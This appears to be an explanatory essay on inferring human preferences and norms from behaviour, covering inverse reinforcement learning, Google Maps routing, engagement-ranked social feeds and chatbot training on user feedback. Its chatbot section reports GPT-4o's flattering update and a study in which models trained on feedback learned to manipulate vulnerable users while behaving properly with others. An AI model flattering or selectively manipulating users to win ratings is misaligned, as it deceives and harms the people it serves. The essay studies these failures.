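The orchard had no *sanctions*, the signs of approval or disapproval that people use to uphold a norm. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), an action is normative if a community's usual sanctions support it. On this view, a machine that sees only well-behaved people misses the most direct evidence of a norm, which is what happens when someone breaks it.

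*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether AI models can learn from sanctions. The model is a newcomer running errands in a simulated café or shop, where a hidden rule applies to everyone, such as which door to leave by or how to queue. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red X that everybody can see. The 50 rules used in the study are arbitrary, so the model cannot rely on manners it has already learned. After 200 steps, it has to run new errands without breaking the rule.

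Claude Opus 5 managed this in 55.3% of the tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, it succeeded in 90.7%, so most of the difficulty was in discovering the rule. The best human attempts at each rule succeeded in 88%, which shows what people can achieve rather than how a typical person would do.

The models learned most from their own violations, less from other people's, and almost nothing from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule that nobody could move within six squares of a member of another group. It observed others make 173 such moves without a penalty, but revised the rule only after receiving a penalty itself. A program that updated its beliefs by Bayes' theorem should have dropped the rule after a few such moves. Human participants said they had relied mostly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on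 their own mistakes.

Real sanctions are usually harder to interpret than a red X. *Reading the Room* (2026) notes that people often show disapproval through silence, avoidance or withdrawing cooperation, none of which identifies the rule that was broken. A guest who is never invited back may not know whether the reason was something they did, something they said or the host's new job. *SCENE* (2026) tests models on a similar problem in group chats, where they must notice that the others have sanctioned them and adapt.

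### Crossing the road

Another way to find a norm is to compare encounters that go well with ones that go badly. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, recorded 3,456 short games among 96 people. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car approaching the same crossing. Players earned 50 points for going first and lost points for changing speed. In a collision, the driver lost 100 points and the pedestrian lost 150.

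The successful encounters differed from the rest in three ways: it became clear early who would go first, one player pressed on while the other gave way, and the player with the better starting position or speed usually went first. The researchers wrote these principles into the instructions for language models, then trained smaller programs to copy the models' decisions fast enough to play against people. When the instructions included the principles, the program and its human partner together scored nearly four times as much as when the instructions only described the game neutrally, and 43% more than two human players. The human partners' own scores were also higher than with any other version of the program.

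Programs that learned by imitating the human players did worse. The one trained only on the best encounters did worse than those trained on a wider range, apparently because its training data had no examples of anyone recovering from a bad start.

This is good evidence that stating a principle can work better than copying behaviour. It is weaker evidence that a machine can discover norms, because the researchers found the principles themselves, after choosing the players' combined score as the measure of success. The study also does not show that players disapproved of anyone who ignored the principles, so the principles may be good tactics rather than norms. Much of the improvement came from caution, since the combined score was only 12% higher than with an instruction to put avoiding collisions first. The principles also worked when the researchers added them to a reward function. This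 qualifies Arnold and colleagues' objection, since a reward function can include some rules of conduct once somebody has identified them.

### What people do and what they condemn

A record of behaviour includes conduct that the group considers wrong. Arnold and colleagues describe a shop with a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to the customer. Buying it leaves the customer $30 better off. Stealing it brings $60, less a penalty of 100 if the shop catches the thief, so theft pays more than buying when the chance of getting caught is below 30%. An IRL agent that watches such customers will learn to shoplift, even if they would all call shoplifting wrong.

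*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) distinguishes *descriptive norms*, which emerge from what people do, from *injunctive norms*, which people explicitly reinforce. Sanctions can help a machine tell the two apart. But people often don't sanction conduct they disapprove of, and some of the rules they enforce are unjust. Under some of the hidden rules in *NormGym*, the doors or seats a person may use depend on the colour of their shirt, which stands for their social group. A newcomer has to obey these rules to succeed. They are harmless in the simulation, but a machine with the same skill could learn to enforce segregated seating in a real café.

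Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that a machine that learns from a community may pick up its prejudices, as children do from watching adults. They suggest filtering what the machine learns from and what it does. Somebody has to choose a standard for the filter, and that standard can't come from the recorded behaviour. Asking people what they approve of would be a start, though their answers may depend on who else will hear them. A machine that watched households in Riyadh would have learned that wives should not work outside the home, a rule that most of the husbands studied there privately rejected.

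## What has happened when deployed systems treated behaviour as preference?

Companies have built products that learn from the behaviour of millions of people, with mixed results. Inverse reinforcement learning has improved the directions in Google Maps. Social media feeds trained on people's reactions have sometimes favoured angry posts, and chatbots trained this way have sometimes favoured flattering answers.

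### Learning routes from 110 million trips

Google Maps is the largest published application of IRL, according to Rawat and Rust. The existing system ranked routes by travel time, with hand-tuned penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a team at Google used 110 million trips to infer how people trade off travel time against everything else. The reward function has 360 million parameters, almost all of them adjustments for individual stretches of road.

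The team measured quality by how often the suggested route exactly matched the one a person took, on 10 million trips kept out of training. For driving worldwide, this share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. For two-wheelers such as scooters, it rose from about 45% to 56% in nine test areas, a relative gain of 24%. An exact match is a strict test, because one different turn counts as a failure. The average overlap between suggested and actual driving routes rose only from 69% to 72%.

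The choice of behavioural model made little difference. For driving in the nine test areas, the Boltzmann model matched 49.9% of trips at best, the maximum entropy model 50.1%, and a margin method 48.5%. A new hybrid, which assumes that people weigh many routes for the next few turnings and then take the best one, matched 50.3%. Replacing the detailed reward function with a simple formula had a larger effect, lowering the hybrid's match rate to 45.5%.

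In Nottingham, the old Google Maps routing system sent drivers on a long detour because the map listed the better road as private. The road has a gate, but it is almost always open and drivers regularly went through. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) corrected the problem by giving the road a large positive reward. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) presents this as a success, and for drivers in Nottingham it is one. But the reward mostly makes up for an error in the map, so it shouldn't be read as a preference for the gated road. If the owner started locking the gate at night, the same reward would send drivers to a closed road until Google updated the reward.

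A match also doesn't prove that a driver liked the route best. Google recorded the trips while people were using the app's navigation, so some drivers were presumably just following its suggestions. The team acknowledges that some of the learned rewards will not reflect what travellers prefer. Barnes reports that the new routes also did well in live tests with users, but gives no figures.

Even so, route choice suits IRL unusually well. The traveller enters a destination, so the method only has to infer how they trade off one route against another. The road map lists nearly all the options, and taking a turning reliably leads to the next road. The average drive in the data lasts 13 minutes, and the model needs no discount factor. Route choice therefore largely avoids the two errors that Skalse and Abate found so damaging, a wrong discount factor and wrong transition probabilities. Drivers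 also rarely choose a turning to impress others, and they can ignore a suggested route they dislike, which gives Google evidence of the mistake.

### A user who keeps scrolling

The designers of a social media feed know much less about what their users came for. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study a platform whose operators want only to make users happy, but judge happiness by how long users stay. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a guest's empty bowl of crisps when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away. Refilling it might have been right if the bowl had contained salad.

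In their model, each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. It gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough, and after each post it wants another with probability q. With probability p, a post triggers the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next post whatever the reflective self wants. The time spent on each post would be worth W elsewhere.

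A session therefore has two parts. The user first reads an average of 1/(1 − q) posts that they want to read, and gains v − W from each. They then read another p/(1 − p) posts on average because they are hooked, and lose W on each. This gives

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

length of session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If the value would be negative, the user doesn't open the app at all. Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so that the user wants to read five posts:

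| Chance that a post hooks the user (p) | Average posts read | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

As the posts become harder to resist, the user reads more of them and gets less out of the session. A platform that can change only p, and maximises the length of the session, will set p to 0.83, where the user would be just as well off without the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising session length leaves the user at this point of indifference for any v greater than W and any q below 1. If the platform raises p slightly further, the user quits. An analyst who had seen sessions getting steadily longer would not expect this.

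Suppose another platform improves its posts so that people want to read more of them, with q = 0.875 and p = 0. Its sessions also last eight posts on average, but they are worth 8 to the user instead of 2. Average session length can't distinguish the two platforms. A survey might, because users of the first would say they had wanted to read five posts, and users of the second would say eight.

They show that time spent is a reasonable guide to people's preferences if no posts are very hard to resist and all posts are about equally valuable. It can fail even for people who never act on impulse. For example, a long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching longer than a short video that answers their question.

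The model is purely theoretical, and it assumes that the reflective self's wants are the real ones. It also assumes that users correctly foresee how long they will stay. Someone who expects each time to read only five posts, much as Alice always expected to start work tomorrow, might keep opening an app that leaves them worse off. The model also doesn't cover people who stay because everyone else is there, like many of the students who used TikTok.

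### What people said about their Twitter feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether a feed built on engagement shows people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed.

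This chronological feed is a useful comparison because people choose whom to follow. If someone follows angry accounts, both feeds will contain angry tweets, so a difference between the feeds comes from the ranking. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The table gives the effect of the ranking in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.5 a medium one:

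| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's happiness after reading | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Yet participants valued its tweets only slightly more than the latest ones from accounts they followed, and they valued its political tweets less. So the conflict between what held their attention and what they said they wanted was mainly about politics, and the evidence doesn't show that they disliked the ranking in general.

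Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty collected, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than the ranked feed did, and about as much towards the other side.

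The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally, and the study covered only one moment in time. The researchers also cite an experiment by Guess and others on Facebook and Instagram, which found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political sides over periods of up to three months.

One reason for the conflict may be that people engage with posts they object to. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others. They compared each person's ranking of these values with the values expressed in posts. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts the person followed, but −0.15 for the values the feed tended to promote.

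The posts people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was close to zero (−0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans). But according to code Twitter published in 2023, its ranking gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to argue, this weighting will lead Twitter to show them more posts they are likely to argue with.

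Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people. When they repeated the study, the feed's correlation with users' values was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans, so the mismatch may not affect everyone.

### Should a platform believe clicks or answers?

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, because survey answers may not predict behaviour and people may tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. On this view, someone who reads angry tweets every day but claims not to want them is describing the person they would like to be. Supporters of surveys reply that people often click out of impulse or habit, whereas a question gives them a reason to think.

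The Twitter study shows that clicks and survey answers differ, but not which is the better guide, so it cannot settle this dispute. People's behaviour over longer periods provides a partial test. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in rankings can make people more likely to keep using a platform. If so, the answers contain some information about people's later choices that clicks miss. But people may keep coming back out of habit, so this doesn't prove that the answers reflect what is good for them.

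Asking people what they prefer does not remove every bias either. Agan and others found that ranking Facebook posts by stated preference, instead of by engagement, reduced how much people saw from their own racial or religious group. In the Twitter study, ranking by stated preference increased how much people saw from their own political group. People may favour their own political side when they reflect as well as when they act on impulse.

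Platforms also collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so most proposals combine the two. That seems sensible, since a large disagreement between them suggests that the platform has misunderstood one of them.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

Chatbot developers also learn from people's reactions. They train a *reward model* to predict which answers people will like, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the model scores highly. Unlike in the IRL described so far, people react to the machine's behaviour instead of demonstrating their own, but developers still have to infer what people want from how they react.

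On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so we don't know how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

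OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery before release. It relied on the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial had the same weakness as the new reward, because both measured whether people liked the answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

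The problem also occurs when people compare answers rather than click a thumbs-up button. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of comparisons that Anthropic collected to train its models. Whether an answer matched the user's views was among the best predictors of whether people preferred it, and people sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one.

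### Training assistants on hearts and thumbs

Meta has deliberately tested a similar signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training versions of Meta's assistant to earn heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users give to about one message in a thousand. The reward model predicted these reactions very well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in how often users gave hearts.

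In live tests, giving users' heart reactions a small weight in training raised their frequency by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell more with the larger weight. Optimizing too strongly for hearts could also produce an assistant that kept ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often give a heart at the end of a warm conversation, so a loving goodbye is a good way to get one. They rarely give one to a refusal, even when the assistant is right to refuse.

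Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who give them more often are also more likely to come back. But this doesn't show that getting the same person to give more hearts makes them more satisfied. The 28% increase in hearts amounts to only about three extra per 10,000 messages, so we learn little from it about what people thought of the other messages.

Average reactions can also hide harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of them were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. A trial that measured only average ratings would probably have missed the manipulation.

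*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful patterns in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. The researchers also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received more thumbs-up than average.

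Some people sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying the words were not their own. A rating given on the spot can't reflect regret that comes later. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings might reflect a real wish to let somebody else decide. It is impossible to tell from ratings alone whether a person had this wish or felt a passing pleasure that they would regret.

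### What separates the good cases from the bad

| | Routes | Feeds | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system knows about the person's goal | The destination | Very little | What the person asks for, but often not why |
| What the reaction may mean | The route was acceptable | Interest, approval, habit or anger | The answer was useful, or pleasant to read |
| When the person can judge the result | Within minutes | Often after the session, if at all | Sometimes weeks later |
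| What the system can change | The choice of roads | The choice among a vast number of posts | Every word of the answer |

Prediction accuracy does not explain the difference. Meta's reward model predicted changes in the number of hearts very well, whereas Google's system failed to match half of all drives exactly.

What a system can do to change people's reactions probably matters more. Google Maps uses past trips to choose among existing roads to a place the driver has picked, so a small error in the rewards will usually delay the driver by a few minutes. A feed has far more options, and a chatbot can write almost anything. If a company trains either to maximise reactions, the system is likely to find posts or answers that get a reaction without doing the person any good, even if these were rare in the original data.

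Commercial incentives can make this worse, because platforms that sell advertising earn more when people stay longer. But removing the incentive would not solve the problem, since the platform in the two-selves model harms its users even though it is trying to make them happy.

The same product can also provide both good and bad evidence. Likes on X fit people's values better than replies do, and OpenAI still finds a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong. Google's trips are good evidence of which routes drivers will accept, but they would be poor evidence for a council deciding whether to close a residential street to through traffic, because drivers who use the street as a short cut reveal nothing about what its residents want.

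## Can richer models of people close the gap?

If the errors come from modelling people too simply, a more accurate model should reduce them. Researchers have tried to learn people's biases from data, to use the information about human motives in language models, and to have machines ask people questions. Others argue that preferences are the wrong target.

### Learning biases from data

A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work. But an analyst who explains the delay by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, as Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. An assistant relying on that inference could then delete the draft so that the student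 can enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to serve as the behavioural model, rather than choosing a bias in advance. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. If the researchers know the rewards, they can adjust the network until its policies match the person's behaviour. With the trained network, they can then adjust the rewards in the same way to find out what the person wants in a new task.

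Behaviour alone cannot reveal both a person's biases and their rewards, so the researchers made two assumptions. The first, which they call strong, is that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. The second is that either the analyst knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks, or the person is close to optimal. In the near-optimal version, they first trained the network to imitate a simulated perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

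They tested both versions on simulated people with five biases: two forms of hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence and underconfidence. Some of these people also made random mistakes. A machine then acted on the inferred rewards, and the table shows what share of the best possible reward it earned, averaged over the five biases:

| Behavioural model | Biased people who make no random mistakes | Biased people who also make random mistakes |
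|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 86% | 55% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann behaviour | 75% | 84% |
| Network that learns the bias, some rewards known | 87% | 93% |
| Network that learns the bias, no rewards known | 87% | 85% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal behaviour | 95% | 56% |

In each column, the networks that learned the bias did at least as well as the better of the two networks with a fixed assumption. This is useful because an analyst often won't know which column applies. But neural networks plan only approximately, which makes them less accurate. The last row shows that when people made no random mistakes, an exact planner that ignored their biases beat every network. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the benefit of learning biases, and recommended combining data with what psychologists already know.

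The near-optimal starting point was essential. Without it, the network predicted a perfect planner's moves in new grids more accurately (72% instead of 64%), but the machine, acting on the inferred rewards, obtained only 2.6% of the possible reward. This kind of result is what one would expect from Christiano's argument that better prediction does not separate wants from mistakes.

### Habits as well as slips

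The Boltzmann model treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones, but real people tend to repeat their mistakes. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who takes a slower route to work four days in a row. Even given the commuter's rewards, a Boltzmann model will still predict the faster route on the fifth day.

Their alternative applies the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single choices:

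P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that the person can expect from following policy π. Suppose the commuter has one of two habits, taking the slow route on 95% of days or the fast route on 95% of days, and the better habit is 7.39 times as likely. Before any observations, the chance of the slow route is 0.16. It rises to 0.70 after one day on the slow route and to 0.95 after four.

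Laidlaw and Dragan tested the idea on recordings of real people playing *Overcooked*. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as a program trained to imitate many other players, although it adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes.

In that study the researchers knew the reward, since everyone was making soup, and they left the inference of unknown rewards to later work. But the same idea would have helped the program at the dinner table. Suppose a guest has a habit of taking either small slices or large ones 95% of the time, and the habit is again 7.39 times as likely to match their taste as to go against it. After three small slices, the probability that the guest likes small slices is 0.88, compared with 0.998 under the Boltzmann model. After three hundred it is still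 0.88, because a habit that goes against the guest's taste explains the repetition as well as one that matches it. This confidence is more sensible, but it depends on the figure of 7.39, which somebody still has to assume.

Later work has been fairly modest. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary from state to state, so that a model could describe a student who chooses films reliably and plans revision badly. A more ambitious attempt, *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026), trains a network to estimate what a pedestrian wants and which of 24 places the pedestrian believes to be open. The network predicts the destination from these estimates and the route so far, so a researcher can change one estimate and see how the prediction changes. For example, marking a café as closed in the pedestrian's estimated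 beliefs lowers the predicted probability that the pedestrian is going there.

This addresses the problem of the walker who went to a closed café, but only in simulation. The training data included every simulated pedestrian's true beliefs and desires, which no record of real people contains, and Doering and colleagues do not claim that behaviour alone would reveal them. One of the network's main clues is a difference between a pedestrian's usual and recent destinations. The simulated pedestrians' tastes never change, so one who stops going to a favourite café probably believes it is closed, whereas a real person may have stopped liking the coffee.

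### What language models can tell us about motives

Language models are trained on an enormous amount of writing in which people explain why they do things. They might therefore supply the shared assumptions that, according to Mindermann and Armstrong, no observer can get from behaviour alone. For example, a model that has learned about table manners could suggest that a guest's small slice might be a sign of politeness, even without data on how the guest eats in private.

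Language models can already answer general questions about what people care about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu asked GPT-5.2 which features of a robot's path would matter to a typical person while it carried a cup of coffee. The answers let the robot ignore its distance to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, and concentrate on the laptop, the table, the bystander and the tilt of the cup.

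Finding out what one particular person wants is harder. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant could learn to recommend doctors who explain things well, or simply to recommend family doctors. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests which kind of pattern language models learn. It shows a model 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a user always prefers, for example, a formally worded option that avoids harm to an informally worded one that promotes justice. It then swaps the styles and has the model predict whether the user will stick with the value or the style.

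The nine models followed the underlying value only 30% of the time on average, ranging from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Showing them more choices made no difference. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, apparently because their reasoning focused on the surface features. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised the average only to 33%.

The earlier choices fit both explanations equally well, so the 30% is not an error rate. A user may really care more about tone, just as the student may really enjoy revising. The result with explicit instructions is more worrying, because the models had been told what to look for. They did well in separate tests where the researchers named the values that the options expressed, so they seem to have trouble recognising the value from the choices. We don't know how well people would do, because none of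 the study's three tests with human participants asked them to infer a value from someone's choices. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may do better.

A more recent experiment, *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), had language models negotiate over five issues, such as the terms of a job offer. Each side had a private sheet showing how many points each issue was worth to it. Afterwards, a model read the transcript as an onlooker with a points sheet of its own, and had to name one negotiator's top priority:

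| Onlooker's own points sheet | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Same priorities as the negotiator | 66.6% |
| Its original sheet | 53.8% |
| Reversed priorities | 51.6% |

Guessing would give 20%, so the model did learn something from the conversation. But the transcripts were identical in every row, so the 15-percentage-point difference between the first and last rows can only come from the onlooker's own interests. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone changed the result by about 5 points, and describing the negotiator as senior or junior had no effect.

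Using oneself as a guide to others is often reasonable, and people do it too. But an assistant that does this makes its least reliable inferences about people when their interests differ from the ones it has been told to pursue. If a shop tells an assistant to sell desserts, the assistant might conclude too quickly that a customer wants one. The model's stated confidence would give little warning of a mistake, since it averaged 0.54 when the answer was right and 0.52 when it was wrong.

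A single model gave all the answers, so others may be less biased. But the negotiations also suggest that the models understood each other poorly. They reached a deal 96% of the time, yet in 77% of those deals they failed to get the best outcome on the one issue where both sides wanted the same thing. Picking at random among deals acceptable to both sides would have done about as well on that issue. Li and colleagues note that nobody could detect this failure by reading the polite and cooperative transcripts.

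Even the strongest recent models have trouble with the related task of working out the hidden social rules of the simulated café and shop described earlier. For now, it seems safer to use language models to generate possible motives than to identify the correct one.

### Asking instead of watching

A robot learns little from watching someone make coffee quickly and silently. A person who wanted it to learn would show it where to find the spare coffee, and the robot might ask what a button does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, models this teaching and learning as a game between a person who knows the reward function and a robot that doesn't. Both earn the person's reward, so both gain when the person teaches and the robot learns.

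In one of their examples, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.54 and a staple at 0.46, and the robot starts with no idea which they prefer:

| The person makes | Value of these | The robot makes | Value of these | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.08 | 90 paperclips | 48.60 | 49.68 |
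| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Someone working alone would make two paperclips, but the robot would then infer a strong preference for paperclips and make nothing else. By making one of each, the person loses 0.08 but gains 1.40 from the robot's better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if nobody were watching is generally not the best way to teach. A robot should therefore expect people to behave differently when they know it is learning from them.

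Merker and colleagues tested a robot that also asks for help. People who show a robot how to carry a mug may concentrate on keeping it upright and pay no attention to a nearby laptop. The robot's model allows for this by giving each feature of the path its own level of attention:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(path)).

Here φᵢ measures a feature such as the distance to the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. Behaviour depends only on the product of βᵢ and θᵢ, so a person who forgot about the laptop behaves just like one who doesn't care about it. The robot looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations.

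In a study with 12 participants and a real robot arm, when the robot named the feature it had failed to learn, the reward it could earn rose by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of rewards among the test paths. The reward fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without any explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed the path it would take. Participants who saw only the path often misjudged which feature the robot had failed to learn.

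These are small changes, and a better choice of questions can achieve more. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people choose between pairs of robot paths. The method takes different things the person might want, finds the best path for each, and alters the scene to make the answer as informative as possible. For example, it might change the surface of a road to find out whether someone dislikes asphalt or just long routes. After six questions, the median correlation between the inferred and correct rewards was 0.97 in a tabletop task, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods. In a delivery task it was 0.78, compared with 0.57 and 0.38. CRED's advantage over the other methods was statistically significant in every comparison except 0.97 against 0.75.

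### Why answers also need a model of the speaker

The robot that named a feature did better only because it also changed how it interpreted the new demonstrations, assuming that participants had concentrated on that feature and paid less attention to everything else. Without this assumption, the gain of 0.021 became a loss of 0.017. The participants did control the other features less carefully after hearing the explanation. A robot that did not allow for this could have inferred that they no longer minded spilling the coffee.

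Merker, Walker and Bobu's follow-up study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), replaced the new demonstrations with choices between two paths. Another 12 participants each answered ten questions per task. The robot learned more when it discarded its unreliable conclusions about the neglected feature before asking, and also when it told people which feature to focus on. Doing both helped more than the two separate gains added together.

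But if someone compares two paths by focusing only on their distance from the laptop, the robot can't learn from the answer how much that distance matters compared with keeping the mug upright. In simulations with one neglected feature, the robot's performance improved over the first few focused questions and then declined. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance them all.

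In all three studies, the researchers told participants what to want, such as keeping the mug away from the laptop. This let them check the robot's conclusions, but it also removed much of the difficulty. Outside the laboratory, people may not know what they want, or may not want to say. If an assistant asks a polite guest in front of the host which slice they want, the guest will probably choose the small one. An assistant that takes this answer as the guest's real preference makes the same mistake as the program that only watched.

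The remedy is also similar, since the assistant can ask in private. But the assistant can't always learn by asking which of a person's wants should count. A student who puts off revising may sincerely say in the morning that they want to revise tonight, and in the evening, just as sincerely, that they want to watch the film.

### Aiming at something other than preferences

The proposals so far all try to find the right reward function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that no reward function can represent human values, and that AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their social roles.

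One common argument for the first claim concerns choices between very different goods. Suppose someone can't say whether a career in nursing or music would be better for them. If the two careers were equal in value, an extra $100 a year in salary would make nursing the better choice. Yet most people in this position would still be undecided. So neither career is better, and they are not equal either. A reward function can't express this, because it gives each career a number, and either two numbers are equal or one is larger.

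The second claim is easier to see in practice. We judge doctors partly by how well they satisfy their patients' wishes, but we also expect them to tell the truth, keep secrets and refuse to prescribe harmful drugs. A chatbot that followed a similar norm of honesty would not flatter people, even if flattery earned it more clicks on the thumbs-up button. A household assistant could follow a rule of offering guests a choice of slice out of the host's hearing, without first working out whether they like small slices or are being polite. Machines also follow written norms more easily than norms they must discover, as the tests in the simulated café and shop showed.

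Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had earlier set out the opposing view, in which the robot's only objective is to maximise the person's reward, though it is uncertain what that reward is. Someone who holds this view can answer the argument about careers by keeping several reward functions instead of one. Some would rank nursing higher and others music, and a small rise in salary would not change that. The assistant would recommend an option only if every function ranked it highest, and would otherwise leave the decision to the person. This seems a good reply to that argument, although it gives up the idea that one reward function can describe what a person wants.

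Defenders of preferences can also point out that many roles require knowing what people want. A good waiter has to know which dish each diner would like, and an assistant that follows every norm of its role still has to decide which film to suggest. Norms can rule out manipulating the person or revealing their secrets, but the assistant still has to infer their tastes, with all the difficulties described so far. Norms are therefore more convincing as a limit on what a machine may do with its inferences than as a replacement for them.

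Someone also has to choose the norms. Letting the people affected negotiate them seems fairer than leaving the choice to a company, but people may not say openly what they think. Most of the husbands studied in Riyadh in 2018 privately thought that women should be allowed to work outside the home, yet a public meeting of husbands there might have agreed that a recruitment assistant should not offer their wives such jobs.

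## What does a good fit to past behaviour prove?

Before a machine acts on an inferred reward function, its designers will want to know whether the function is right. They can't compare it with what the person wants, because that is what they were trying to find out. But they can measure how well it predicts recorded behaviour, test it in a changed simulation, or examine the function itself. These checks catch some errors, but a reward function can pass them and still lead a machine to do something the person would hate.

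### Predicting choices outside the training data

The most common check is *held-out prediction*. The analyst fits the reward function to part of the records and tests how well it predicts the rest. In the test on Pittsburgh's taxi drivers, nearly 80% of the predicted route matched the real one on average. A good score shows that the model has found regular patterns instead of memorising details specific to particular trips.

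The score can't distinguish between reward functions that predict the same behaviour. For example, a student who wants the grade and a student who enjoys revising behave differently only once the school passes everyone, and the held-out records contain no evenings when that was the case.

The Danish study of car taxes had a similar gap in its data because, as Rawat and Rust note, the tax had varied little. A model of Danish buyers could therefore predict held-out sales very well and still give us little reason to trust its forecast for a large tax cut.

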